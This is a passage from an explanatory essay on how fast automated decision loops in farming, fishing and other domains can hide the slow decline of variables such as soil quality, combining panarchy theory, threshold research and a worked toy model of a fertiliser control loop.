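# Speed and scale mismatches between automated decisions and slowly changing ecological and social variables

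## Fast variables, slow variables and panarchy

Automated systems now run parts of farming, fishing, trading and the ranking of information, and they adjust their decisions every season, every hour or every few microseconds. They depend on things that change far more slowly, such as soil, fish stocks and public trust, and may damage them before people notice or manage to respond.

On a farm, for example, a program may read the moisture sensors and weather forecast each morning and set the day's water and fertiliser to keep the crop on target. The soil takes decades or longer to change. If it gets slightly poorer each year and the program compensates with slightly more fertiliser, harvests stay good, and someone who looks only at the harvest figures has no reason to worry.

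No one has tested this argument as a whole. Its parts come from several fields, but its two core ideas come from ecology. They are the distinction between fast and slow variables, and panarchy, a framework that describes nature and society as linked cycles of growth, collapse and renewal at different speeds and scales. If the argument holds, it may describe one route to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in its functions. It may also turn out to describe an old resource management problem in which machines now make the decisions faster.

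### Fast and slow variables

A fast variable is a quantity that users watch and manage directly, such as this year's yield, a catch, a price or the number of clicks on a post. A slow variable changes much more gradually and shapes how the fast variable behaves. In a 2012 paper on these terms, the ecologist Brian Walker and colleagues used the example of a farm, where crop production is the fast variable and soil organic matter, the decayed plant and animal material that helps soil hold water, is the slow one. Rainfall is an external driver because it affects the crop but is not changed by anything the farmer does to the field.

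Slow variables also differ from the things managers control directly. A farmer can double the irrigation in an afternoon but cannot set soil organic matter to a chosen value. Organic matter is part of the system and responds only after a long delay to how people treat the land, so the farmer can only change what goes into the soil and wait for the effect.

An automated loop is a system that repeatedly measures, decides and acts, with little or no human review of each decision. Its program can track a fast variable and adjust a control without including the slow variable at all. This allows compensation, which means adding inputs or effort to keep a fast variable on target while the underlying slow variable declines. A few equations can reproduce this effect.

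People overlooked slow variables long before decisions were automated. The ecologist C. S. Holling, who did much to develop panarchy, argued that changes in a system are visible in its fast variables but often not in its slow ones. Holling (2004), *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, used wetlands as an example. The vegetation passes from open pond to sawgrass to fire in a few decades, so people who stay in the area can see it change. The wetland's survival depends on peat, which builds up over hundreds of years. Holling thought that the fast variables in societies are economic and the slow ones are educational and cultural, and that the most effective people often handle the slow ones badly because they concentrate on matters like return on investment.

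Holling, Gunderson and Ludwig (2002) made a similar complaint about economics in *In Quest of a Theory of Adaptive Change*, the opening chapter of *Panarchy*. They wrote that standard theory deals well only with the fast-moving variables that define present conditions, and that applied economists tend to discount the future so heavily that anything more than a decade or two away has no influence on today's decisions. In *A mechanistic framework for social–ecological mismatches*, Cumming (2022) attributed part of the problem to human perception. People cope well with processes that run their course within a lifetime, but much worse with change that is long and slow or spreads over large areas. Both works are essays by experienced ecologists, who describe the blind spot but don't measure it. Cumming also acknowledged that people have become better at measuring slow change, which is a point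 in favour of more computing.

The idea that slow variables matter has broader support, at least in ecosystems. In *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006) drew on two workshops that compared 15 regional case studies from around the world. They concluded that three to five key variables determine the critical changes in a region. In ecosystems, the variables that control large shifts tend to be slow, such as soil, long-lived organisms and the sediment chemistry of Wisconsin lakes. The pattern was less consistent in societies, where the controlling variable might be slow, like culture, or fast, like a fad or a new technology.

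Walker and colleagues also noted that "slow" can mean a low rate of change or a low frequency of change. Organic matter changes a little every year, while a constitution may stay the same for fifty years and then change in a week. Monitoring can therefore detect a trend in a variable that changes gradually, but it gives no warning of change in one that changes rarely.

### Thresholds, hysteresis and resilience

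Slow decline is more worrying when a system has a threshold, a level of a slow variable beyond which the system moves towards a different state, as when grassland turns to bare ground. A farmer who lost one per cent of the soil's quality and one per cent of the crop each year would see where things were heading, but when a threshold is crossed, the harm can be out of proportion to the decline.

Ecologists were studying how fast and slow variables interact well before panarchy became popular. In 2000 the journal *Ecosystems* carried both *Hares and Tortoises* (Carpenter and Turner, 2000), on this interaction, and a mathematical treatment, *Geometric Analysis of Ecological Models with Slow and Fast Processes* (Rinaldi and Scheffer, 2000). Rinaldi and Scheffer's method uses the difference in speed. The analyst treats the slow variable as fixed, works out where the fast variables would settle,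 then moves the slow variable a little and repeats. For a while the resting point only drifts, but at some value of the slow variable it may vanish, and the fast variables jump to another resting point far away. Mathematicians call this a catastrophic bifurcation. The jump doesn't need a dramatic event to set it off, and the slow variable may have moved no further that year than in any other.

Hysteresis means that undoing a change takes more than restoring the conditions under which it happened. To illustrate with invented numbers, the grass in a pasture might die off once organic matter falls below 2 per cent of the soil. It might then need 3 per cent to return, rather than just over 2, because bare ground loses the rain and topsoil that grass would have held. If the soil gains a tenth of a percentage point per decade, rising from 2 to 3 per cent would take a century. Walker and colleagues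 describe shifts like this as effectively irreversible, meaning that no one can reverse them on a timescale that society cares about.

Resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb while keeping the same basic structure and function. A pasture with 4 per cent organic matter in its soil may feed as many cattle in an ordinary year as one with 2.1 per cent, but a single drought could leave the poorer one bare. Undesirable systems can also be very resilient, and Walker and colleagues give harsh dictatorships and the desertified parts of the Sahel as examples.

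Growing swings in the fast variable, which ecologists call rising variance, may warn that a threshold is near. Near a threshold, a shock of a given size tends to push the variable further and for longer. On the farm, soil with less organic matter holds less water, so a dry fortnight reduces the harvest more, and yields start to swing from year to year even though their average has hardly moved. In principle, a program that waters the crop through every dry fortnight could hide this warning by flattening the swings. The sign of trouble may then appear in the water bill, where nobody is looking for it. This effect of automation is an inference, and ecologists did not establish it in the field.

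### The adaptive cycle, revolt and remember

Thresholds explain how one system can tip, while panarchy is a framework meant to explain how systems of different sizes and speeds affect one another. The name combines Pan, the unpredictable Greek god, with the idea of a hierarchy of scales. Holling first described the framework in a journal in 2001, and a book on it followed a year later.

Panarchy's building block is the adaptive cycle, which has four phases. In a forest, pioneer plants first move into open ground where light and nutrients are plentiful (growth). Slower species then take over, wood and nutrients accumulate, and the forest becomes more tightly connected and less flexible (conservation). A fire, storm or pest outbreak breaks up this structure and frees what the forest had stored (release). Seeds, survivors and newcomers then form much the same forest or something else (reorganisation).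 Ecologists label the phases r, K, omega and alpha. Growth and conservation form the forward loop, which is slow and fairly predictable. Release and reorganisation form the back loop, which is supposed to be quick and hard to predict.

Resilience is high during growth and falls during conservation. So a system can look richest, with the most wood standing or the most capital invested, at about the time it is least resilient. Holling added that the longer a system stays locked in this condition, the bigger the eventual collapse.

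The cycles are nested, from leaves to trees to stands to whole forests. Holling put their range at from centimetres and days to hundreds of kilometres and millennia. Human systems have similar layers. Individual preferences change quickly, markets more slowly, and social institutions more slowly still. The large, slow levels mostly constrain the small, fast ones, but panarchy also includes the influence of small, fast levels on large, slow ones.

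"Remember" is the term for slow levels guiding recovery at faster ones. After a fire, the seeds in the soil and the species in the surrounding forest help determine what grows back. In a society, organisations and institutions hold this kind of memory.

"Revolt" is a fast, small collapse that spreads upwards to larger and slower levels. Most small collapses stay small, but Walker and colleagues describe two conditions under which they spread: the small cycles are synchronized, so that they all collapse together, or they are so tightly connected that one collapse sets off the next. If trees across a whole landscape are the same age, a pest outbreak can spread from patch to patch, while a mixed landscape stops it. A thousand farms that run the same program on the same data might become synchronized in a similar way. Here the argument extends the 2006 propositions, which concern regions managed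 by people, to automation.

Holling's 2001 paper counts mutual trust among the things that accumulate slowly during the forward loop. Walker and colleagues list it among the resources a society draws on during release and reorganisation, and warn that losing too much capital of any kind at that stage can leave a system stuck in a poor but stable condition. On this account, a loss of trust harms a society mainly when something else goes wrong.

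### Speed mismatch and scale mismatch

A speed mismatch is a large gap between how often a system makes decisions and how quickly the variables it depends on change or can recover. A scale mismatch is a poor fit in area, time or organisation between those who decide and the processes their decisions affect. The farm program has a speed mismatch with the soil even if the farmer owns all the land it affects and plans to leave it to grandchildren. A committee that meets once a year to manage half of a river has a scale mismatch, even though its members act slowly.

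The research literature is mostly about scale. Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) hypothesised that many failures in managing natural resources come from a mismatch between the scale of management and the scale of the ecological processes, and gave examples from southern Africa and the southern United States. They define a scale mismatch as a misalignment that disrupts a function of the system, causes inefficiency or leads to the loss of something important. They count time as a dimension of scale, so a speed mismatch would be a special case for them. Separating the terms is still useful because the remedies differ. Cumming and colleagues found that fixing a scale mismatch usually takes institutional change at more than one level, whereas an operator can make a program act less often by changing a setting.

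SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches* (2020) uses oaks and elephants as an example of a mismatch in time. Both live long and breed slowly, and they need steady policies over periods that do not match electoral or administrative terms. Cumming's example is slow-growing hardwoods and the markets that sell them. The mismatch can also run the other way, as when an invasive species or a disease spreads faster than managers can act. The key factor is then response time, the time people need to detect a change, agree on what to do and make the remedy work. For a slow variable with a threshold, the relevant comparison is between response time and the time left before the threshold.

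The spread of timescales is wide even before anyone adds a computer.

| Process | Typical timescale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ecological cycles | days | Holling |
| Electoral or administrative term | five or six years | SARAS Institute |
| Furthest future that counts under heavy discounting | a decade or two | Holling and colleagues |
| Wetland vegetation, from pond to sawgrass | a few decades; about 50 years in the Everglades | Holling |
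| Forest succession, from pioneer to mature species | a century or several | Holling |
| Build-up of wetland peat | hundreds of years | Holling |

Over one fifty-year vegetation cycle in the Everglades, voters would fill an office eight to ten times, and a controller that acted once a day would make about 18,000 decisions. Over three centuries of change in the peat, the same controller would make more than 100,000.

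Those numbers, though alarming, are weak evidence that speed itself causes harm. A thermostat can switch the heating many times a day without harming walls that may stand for a century. In most physical systems, frequency matters less than throughput, the total amount extracted, applied or decided per unit of time. Taking a thousand litres from a well at once leaves the same amount of water behind as taking one litre a thousand times. Anyone who blames speed therefore has to show how faster decisions raise throughput, hide the decline or lengthen the response time relative to the damage.

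Differences in spatial scale call for the same caution, because a mismatch can be part of good management. Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, compared maps of permits with ecological data and found that the permits typically covered larger scales than the ecological patterns. They took this as a sign that management works best at a broader scale than the variation it deals with.

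### The standing of panarchy

Panarchy is a heuristic that suggests where to look but does not predict what will happen or when. Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues (2020), in *Panarchy*, reviewed almost twenty years of its use and described it as a metaphor of what might be. It helps historians and ecologists sort past events into phases, but no one has a reliable way to tell which phase a system is in now. Allen, Angeler and colleagues (2014), in *Panarchy theory and application*, who are sympathetic to the framework, had already conceded that it is hard to test because the processes it covers are complex.

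As part of their review, Rocha and colleagues closely read 42 papers, many of them highly cited. About half were purely conceptual or used panarchy only as a metaphor. Of the 22 empirical cases, most were retrospective and relied on qualitative methods. Six covered centuries, seven covered decades, six covered years and one covered weeks. No case in the sample ran at close to the speed of automated trading or feed ranking, so the sample offers little guidance for applying panarchy to them.

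The adaptive cycle does have some empirical support. In *Quantifying the adaptive cycle*, Angeler, Allen and colleagues (2015) derived predictions from what ecologists already knew about the succession of plankton species, and the data supported all of them. Sundstrom and Allen (2019) went further and proposed that real systems do go through adaptive cycles. However, Rocha and colleagues cite a study by Castell and Schrenk that identified the cycle's phases in European financial crises and in grasslands but found no support for the original theory's claim that the forward and back loops differ in speed. *The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024) was still proposing a seven-step procedure to make applications of the theory more transparent and reliable.

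Another reason for doubt is that the scheme may be too flexible to rule anything out. Holling saw the pattern in forests, in the years after the Berlin Wall fell and in the seven-to-ten-year rhythm of a scientific career. Walker and colleagues list cases that skip phases: a bog can fill in and become a forest without any collapse, and an election reorganises power with no loss of resources. They called their statements propositions because the statements were too loose to be formal hypotheses, and said they would be disappointed if the paper did not look obsolete within a few years.

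The argument about automation needs a slow variable that matters, a threshold or at least a long recovery, and a loop that acts on the fast variable without tracking the slow one. It does not need most of panarchy. Ecologists have good evidence for slow variables and thresholds in lakes, rangelands and soils, and that evidence would hold even if the adaptive cycle turned out to be only a metaphor. Walker and colleagues found many published examples of thresholds in ecosystems but few clear ones in societies, where people can see a threshold coming and choose to avoid or cross it. A claim that public trust has a threshold like a pasture's would therefore need separate evidence.

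## How a control loop can hide the decline of a slow variable

Two equations can describe the farm program that adds a little more fertiliser each year. Working through them shows how long good harvests can hide a decline in the soil, and that this time depends little on how often the program acts.

### The fast-slow equations

Models of this kind pair an equation for the fast variable, x, with one for the slow variable, S:

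dx/dt = f(x, S)

dS/dt = εg(x, S)

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. The functions f and g give the direction and strength of the change for any values of x and S, and the small number ε (epsilon) slows the change in S. If ε is 0.01, S changes roughly a hundred times more slowly than x. This gap justifies the shortcut Rinaldi and Scheffer use, which is to hold the slow variable fixed while the fast one settles. Economists have applied the same separation of fast and slow variables to fishing on coral reefs.

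The second equation also shows why throughput matters more than frequency. Over a year, x may rise and fall thousands of times while S barely changes. The change in S over that year is very close to ε multiplied by the average of g, regardless of how many times x rises and falls.

But the outcome depends on the average damage, which for fertiliser equals the damage from the average dose only if damage is proportional to the dose. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the dose. A dose of 1 every day does 1 unit of damage a day. A dose of 2 every other day delivers the same total but does 4 units of damage each time, or 2 a day on average. Frequent small doses would then damage the soil less, so a machine that can keep giving them would be an improvement.

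Rate-induced tipping is an exception to the rule that speed is harmless. An ecosystem may cope with a change in conditions that arrives slowly but shift to another state if the same change arrives fast. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, with examples that include plankton blooms and bacterial communities. The state in which an ecosystem would settle moves as conditions change. If it moves too quickly, the ecosystem can't keep up and ends up on the wrong side of the boundary between states. Separate shocks can also add up when each one arrives before the system has recovered from the last.

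Both effects depend on how fast the pressure on the ecosystem changes, which is different from how often someone adjusts it. A controller that corrects a pump every second may keep the water level steadier than a farmer would. Even a single decision is more worrying if it lets a controller double pumping across a whole region in a week.

### A farm with invented numbers

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and none of them comes from measured soil loss. Yield Y is the sum of soil quality S and added input F, such as fertiliser:

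Y = S + F

dS/dt = ε[(1 − S) − kF]

Soil in perfect condition has an S of 1. The term (1 − S) is natural recovery, which is stronger when the soil is worse, and kF is the damage done by the input. Let ε be 0.02 a year and k be 2, with S starting at 0.78.

A farmer applies the same input of 0.12 every year. At first, damage (0.24) slightly exceeds recovery (0.22), so the soil gets worse until it reaches 0.76, where the two balance. Yield falls from 0.90 to 0.88, a small loss that anyone who keeps harvest records can see.

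Now suppose that an automated loop runs the farm with a single instruction, to keep yield at 0.90. It sets F to 0.90 − S, whatever S happens to be. Putting that into the soil equation gives

dS/dt = 0.02(S − 0.80)

Below 0.80 the right side is negative, and it becomes more negative as the soil declines. The control loop adds more input as the soil gets poorer, which degrades the soil further. The gap between the soil and 0.80 starts at 0.02 and doubles about every 35 years, while yield stays at 0.90. Under Rinaldi and Scheffer's shortcut, which holds the soil fixed while yield settles, yield reaches 0.90 whether the soil is at 0.78, 0.70 or 0.55, so the harvest figures contain no information about the soil.

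This lasts until the input reaches a ceiling, which might come from cost, law or what the crop can absorb. If the ceiling is 0.4, the input reaches it after about 135 years, when the soil is at 0.5. The soil then falls toward 0.2 and the yield toward 0.6.

| Year | Yield with fixed input | Soil with fixed input | Yield under the loop | Soil under the loop | Input under the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
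| 0 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 135 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the ten years after the input reaches its ceiling in year 135, the automated farm loses more than twice as much yield as the fixed-input farm ever loses. The soil declines at the same rate just before the ceiling as just after it. Yield drops only because the input no longer makes up for the soil's decline.

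The control rule also creates a threshold in the model, at a soil value of 0.80. Under the loop, soil that starts at 0.81 improves and soil that starts at 0.79 gets worse. With the input fixed at 0.12, there is no such threshold, and the soil drifts to 0.76 from any starting point. Horan, Fenichel and colleagues (2011) argue more generally in *Managing ecological thresholds in coupled environmental-human systems* that people's choices, including those of managers, respond to the ecosystem and help determine where its thresholds lie.

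The result depends on the value of k. When k is above 1, input does more harm than good in the long run. With k at 2, a farm that used no input would eventually reach a yield of 1, which is better than either farm in the table. But its yield would immediately drop from 0.90 to 0.78 and take 39 years to get back to 0.90, so an owner might understandably keep adding input. Real inputs may do far less damage than this. If k were 1.8, the soil would improve from the first year and the same loop would gradually reduce the input. The model therefore shows that a loop can hide a decline, but not how often real farms meet the conditions for it.

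### How much the speed of the loop matters

The 135-year figure assumes that the loop adjusts the input continuously, and updating every second gives practically the same result. If the loop updates once a year instead, the input reaches its ceiling after about 138 years. A loop that updates every second makes over 30 million times as many decisions as one that updates yearly, but the crisis arrives less than three years sooner.

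A loop that resets the input only once a decade lasts longer, more than 160 years, because the input lags behind what the target requires and this slightly relieves the soil. Yield also falls between updates, by around 5 per cent in the later decades. A farmer would probably notice this, and would have much more evidence of the soil's decline than under frequent updates.

Damage per unit of input matters far more. Raising k from 2 to 3 cuts the 135 years to about 40. It also hurts the farm with fixed input, where soil now falls towards 0.64 and yield towards 0.76, but the farmer there can see the decline.

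### The price of waiting

The soil can recover while the loop keeps running if someone lowers the yield target far enough. With k at 2, the soil improves whenever the target is below (1 + S)/2. Each decade of delay lowers S, so the target has to be cut further.

| When people act | Soil | Target must be below | Minimum cut from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.78 | 0.89 | about 1 per cent |
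| Year 63 | 0.73 | 0.865 | about 4 per cent |
| Year 135 | 0.50 | 0.75 | about 17 per cent |

A target just under the limit gives almost no recovery, so a realistic cut to the target is larger. At the start, a target of 0.88 would bring the soil back to 0.80 in 35 years. In year 135, even with a target of 0.70, the soil would take about 70 years to return to its starting value of 0.78. Stopping all input would shorten that to 41 years, but the first harvest would be only 0.50.

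For the first several decades, the farmer could easily correct the decline, but the yield figures give no reason to do so. This does not settle whether a farmer in year 135 has lost control of the farm or merely chose a bad target.

### More throughput and better compensation

A farmer who applied the control loop's rule by hand could ruin the soil almost as quickly. Automation therefore makes the damage worse only if it adds something to the rule, which it could do in four ways: by raising throughput, by compensating better for the soil's decline, by suppressing warning signals, or by leaving people too little time to respond.

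Throughput is the simplest. If automatic control makes each unit of output cheaper, the owner may decide to produce more. Raising the target by about 2 per cent, from 0.90 to 0.92, brings the ceiling forward from year 135 to year 84. The equations do not tie a faster loop to a higher target. The target depends on how owners use the savings, and they could equally use them to let the land rest.

Better compensation raises the limit on input, which briefly delays the visible decline but makes the eventual yield lower. If improved equipment lets the farm apply up to 0.5 of input instead of 0.4, yield stays perfect for about 150 years, 15 years longer than before. But the soil has fallen to 0.4 by the time anyone sees trouble, and yield then declines toward 0.5 instead of 0.6.

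A machine can also be better because it puts each dose where the crop will use it, so less of the dose damages the soil. In the model this lowers k, and lowering k from 2 to 1.8 is enough to turn decline into recovery. The two kinds of improvement have opposite effects, and the same piece of equipment could easily include both.

### Suppressed warning signals

Rising variance is used as a warning sign because of the theory of critical slowing down, which holds that the forces pulling a system back after a shock weaken near a threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, express the return time as 1/|λ|, where λ (lambda) measures the strength of the pull. A λ of −0.5 a year gives a return time of two years, and a λ of −0.05 gives twenty. Near the threshold, λ approaches zero and the effects of shocks accumulate faster than the system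 can absorb them. Variance then rises, and each year's value becomes more like the previous year's.

In the toy model the loop flattens the yield completely, and no statistic can extract a warning from a flat line. (The soil record would not show critical slowing down either, since the soil is already below 0.80 when the story begins and is moving away from the dividing line.)

Smoothing may bring the threshold closer as well as hide the danger. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) examined this possibility using three established models, of a lake, a fish stock and a rangeland. The paper defines a safe operating space as the range of conditions in which an ecosystem is unlikely to cross a known threshold. Each model was run with and without a manager who reduces variation over periods of a few years.

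The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus from pollution builds up in the sediment. Without random shocks, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters each year, and it turns permanently murky above 1.84. The simulated manager made small adjustments to discharge from a source such as a sewage plant to offset recent shocks. Water quality became steadier from year to year, but variation over periods longer than about six years increased, and the lake left its clear state at lower levels of pollution than before.

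When the manager adjusted the catch to keep it even over time, the fish stock collapsed at a lower level of fishing pressure. This was partly a throughput effect, because smoothing slightly raised the average catch. In another version, the manager damped the environmental shocks directly and left the fishing rules unchanged, but the stock still became more fragile. On the rangeland, managers steadied the supply of grass by controlling woody plants, and the grass collapsed completely at cattle numbers it had survived without this control. When Carpenter and colleagues reversed the policy, allowing more variation from year to year in exchange for less over the long run, the grass stayed abundant at every stocking level they tried.

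Engineers call a version of this the waterbed effect. In a linear control system, reducing variation at some frequencies increases it at others. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no equally complete theory for nonlinear systems like ecosystems. The result still fits the point about averages. A slow variable averages out a bad month followed by a good one but responds to a run of ten bad years, and this kind of smoothing reduces short-term variation while increasing long-term variation.

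The work supports the suspicion that smoothing can be dangerous, but it consists of simulations with what Carpenter and colleagues call a limited family of models, in which managers act on a scale of years. Carpenter and colleagues did not compare a fast controller with a slow one, so their results are evidence about what a controller aims at rather than how fast it acts. The results are relevant to automation only because machines are good at keeping things steady.

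It is also unclear how much useful warning a control loop could suppress, because early-warning signals perform poorly outside simulations. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on long plankton records from nine lakes. Treating plant and animal plankton separately gave 18 cases, of which they classed only four as critical transitions, the sudden shifts between stable states that the theory describes. Most of the indicators did no better than chance. Combining several species helped a little, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points did badly. In Lake Mendota, one of the nine, the animal plankton changed abruptly but did not show the other marks of a critical transition.

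Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain some of the failures. Many records are too short or too noisy. A random shock can tip a system well before it reaches the threshold, and a rapid change in conditions can tip it without its recovery slowing first. Some systems recover faster as they approach a shift. Variance can also rise before a gradual, harmless change. A loop that erases these signals therefore removes less warning than the theory implies, at least where the signals were never reliable.

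Other records may still contain signs of the decline. In the toy model, input more than triples over 135 years, and the yield per unit of input falls from 7.5 to 2.25. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) describes a similar result in several studies that joined a model of an ecosystem to a model of the people using it. Human responses weakened the warning signals in the ecological data, and only social data, such as average profits or the catch per unit of effort, gave reliable ones. One of these studies, *Profit fluctuations signal eroding resilience of natural resources* (Richter and Dakos, 2015), modelled a community that shares a resource prone to collapse and proposed swings in profit as the signal to watch.

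This is encouraging because firms already keep such figures, but it also comes from models. Adding people to a model also gives it more alternative states. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* points out that this makes it harder to predict which state will follow, even when a warning is clear.

### Less time than people need to respond

Suppose the owners of the automated farm look at the input figures only when input has doubled, and then need 20 years to agree on a remedy and make it work. With k at 2, input doubles after 97 years and reaches the ceiling 38 years later, so they have enough time. With k at 3, input doubles after 25 years and reaches the ceiling 15 years later, so the same response comes five years too late.

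A faster decline does matter here, whatever caused it. If automation raises throughput, it leaves less time for a meeting, a law or a change of farming practice to work. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2019), in *How Does Knowledge Infrastructure Mobilization Influence the Safe Operating Space of Regulated Exploited Ecosystems?*, describe a general difficulty for managers, who often have to act before a critical time using knowledge that may be incomplete or biased. Waiting for better knowledge also leaves less time to act.

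The slowness of ecosystems can give people time to act. Hastings and colleagues point out that a coral reef may already be moving towards a different state, but so slowly that relatively quick action can still save it. A system can also pass a threshold briefly and return if people reverse the pressure before it has fully responded. But the same slowness can mislead people, because a system may look stable for a very long time and then shift as a result of a much earlier change. People who judge by the present state of the reef or the soil may believe they have plenty of time, even though the damaging decision was made decades ago.

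### Whether field data contain thresholds

Much of the worry about slow variables depends on thresholds, and ecologists disagree about how common they are. In 2020 a group of ecologists pooled 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and land-use change. If thresholds were widespread, the responses should have become much more variable beyond some level of pressure, or split into two clusters.

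In 23 of the 36 cases, the response changed as the pressure increased. Only three cases fitted the idea of a new kind of response above a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of soil microbes under fertiliser. None of the 36 showed two clusters. Responses usually grew gradually and varied a great deal, and small pressures sometimes had large effects.

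The group also tested its methods on simulated data and found that a moderate amount of random variation could hide real thresholds. Other ecologists cited this result in a published reply. They argued that pooling many ecosystems blurs thresholds that lie at different levels in different places, and that there is extensive evidence of sudden shifts in individual lakes, forests and coastal waters. They added that people can benefit from knowing that a threshold may exist even if no one can locate it. In experiments with people who harvest a shared resource, that knowledge alone led them to harvest less.

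The original group accepted that thresholds exist but questioned what a list of known cases proves, since researchers who look for a threshold and find none will struggle to publish the result. They also doubted that limits encourage caution. Fishing quotas regularly exceed the levels scientists recommend, and when scientists give a range, officials tend to choose the top of it.

The pooled data have a weakness for slow variables, because the experiments rarely lasted more than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. A threshold in a variable that takes centuries to change might not show up in that time. The group replied that no one can ever test the idea of thresholds if their absence can always be blamed on short observation. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, so researchers need to establish whether a threshold exists in each lake or field instead of assuming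 it.

A steady decline can do serious harm without any threshold. In the version of the farm with k at 3 and a fixed input, the soil has no tipping point, yet yield still falls by about 16 per cent. The automated farm has no natural threshold either. Its soil equation is linear, and the way the loop manages the input produces both the dividing line at 0.80 and the sudden end of the good harvests. Evidence that natural thresholds are rare would therefore weaken the case for sudden ecological collapse, but it would not rule out a long decline that doesn't show in the harvest figures until the loop can no longer compensate.

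## The view that automated speed wears away slow foundations

The farm in the model lost its soil because its owner told the program to hold the harvest steady and gave it no other instruction. Some researchers who study AI and the environment expect real systems to receive much the same instruction, and they expect the damage to spread as farming, forestry and fishing become more automated. None of them sets out the whole argument from beginning to end. Put together, their claims make a case with five steps:

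1. Automated systems optimise what people and sensors measure often, such as yield, catch or sales.
2. People rarely measure slow variables such as soil organic matter, so these have little effect on the system's decisions.
3. The system does well on the fast measure, which persuades its owners and their competitors to automate more.
4. Resilience falls, and the usual figures don't show it.
5. A drought, a pest or some other shock that would once have done little harm exposes the loss.

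The argument can hold even when everyone involved is careful and doing well by the figures they have, and even when rapid decisions do little direct harm to the soil, as in the model. Speed matters because fast variables produce most of the data. If a program records the state of the crop every day and gets a soil test every five years, after ten years it has about 3,650 readings of the crop and two or three of the soil. A method that learns from these data will learn a lot about watering and almost nothing about soil. This is an inference, but probably the best reason to think that speed contributes to the problem.

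### What the systems measure and optimise

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, gives the clearest statement of step 1. It says that designers often give AI systems a single objective that leaves out environmental effects. For example, a program that minimises the cost of a supply chain may choose a shipping route that emits more carbon than rail would. But an expert in waste-sorting robots interviewed for the assessment said that customers set different goals. Some want as much waste as possible to pass through the plant, with minimum standards for what the robots recover, while others want to recover as much recyclable material as they can. The same kind of machine can serve either goal, so a narrow objective is common but not built into the technology.

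Sainte-Marie, Simmet and Terrier (2026), of the French digital science institute Inria, warn in *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* that decisions based on statistics and extrapolation from large datasets may favour the short term over long-term planning. Their essay offers no quantitative assessment. It describes a partial solution that scientists already use, in which one model, built from known mechanisms, provides the slow trend and another, trained on data, provides the rapid changes.

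The evidence that people neglect slow variables is better, and much of it is older than the current interest in AI. Biggs, Schlüter and colleagues (2012), in *Toward Principles for Enhancing the Resilience of Ecosystem Services*, note that monitoring tends to concentrate on fast variables because they vary more and are often easier to observe. Their example, which involved no algorithms, is the Goulburn Broken catchment in southeast Australia. Farmers cleared the native vegetation and the water table slowly rose, but nobody knew until the water passed a critical level and salt damaged the farmland.

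AI researchers seem to have inherited the habit. In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) argues that AI should be "planet-centred" as well as human-centred, and says that AI systems tend to model whatever is observable and measurable. Environmental applications rely heavily on satellite images, while soil health and interactions between species remain underexplored. This observation comes from a systematic review of 792 articles on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so it describes what researchers study, and commercial farm programs may measure more or less.

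### Why success brings more automation

Success on a fast measure can lead to more automation because buyers base their decisions on that measure. The waste-robotics expert told Schön and colleagues that some customers compare the robots only with the cost of human labour, and buy them if the investment pays for itself in less than about two years. A variable that takes decades to respond cannot affect such a decision.

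Efficiency can also increase total use, which economists call a rebound effect. Schön and colleagues regard this as one of the best-supported mechanisms in their review. They cite Meta, which found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of self-driving cars, which use less fuel per mile. One study put the average cut in operating emissions at 21 per cent. But easier travel encourages people to travel more, and estimates of the increase in household mileage range from 2 to 47 per cent, which suggests that nobody can yet say how large this rebound will be. Over their life cycle, including manufacture and infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more than ordinary electric ones. In the toy farm, a rebound means more throughput, which brought the crisis forward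 by decades.

In farming, the incentive may also change the landscape. In *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) point out that automation seems to benefit large farms most, because they can spread its fixed costs over more land. This could encourage farms to become larger and simpler. They also report that many farmers use precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser instead of less, hoping for higher yields. The automated loop in the model did something similar, although here the farmers chose the higher dose themselves.

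Galaz and colleagues searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and investors, to see how widely the technology was spreading. They found 1,114 companies developing sensors, robotics, connected devices or AI analysis for farming, forestry and aquaculture, with farming the most prominent of the three. The count shows commercial interest several years ago, but not how much land or water these products manage or how many of them act without a person approving each decision.

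Schön and colleagues add that automation can become hard to reverse. They describe a feedback loop in which managers rely on data-driven advice about soil or fish stocks, lose their own local knowledge, and then need the system more. This loss of knowledge is also relevant to gradual disempowerment. They constructed the loop to illustrate their framework and did not observe all of it in any one place.

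### Whether resilience falls unseen

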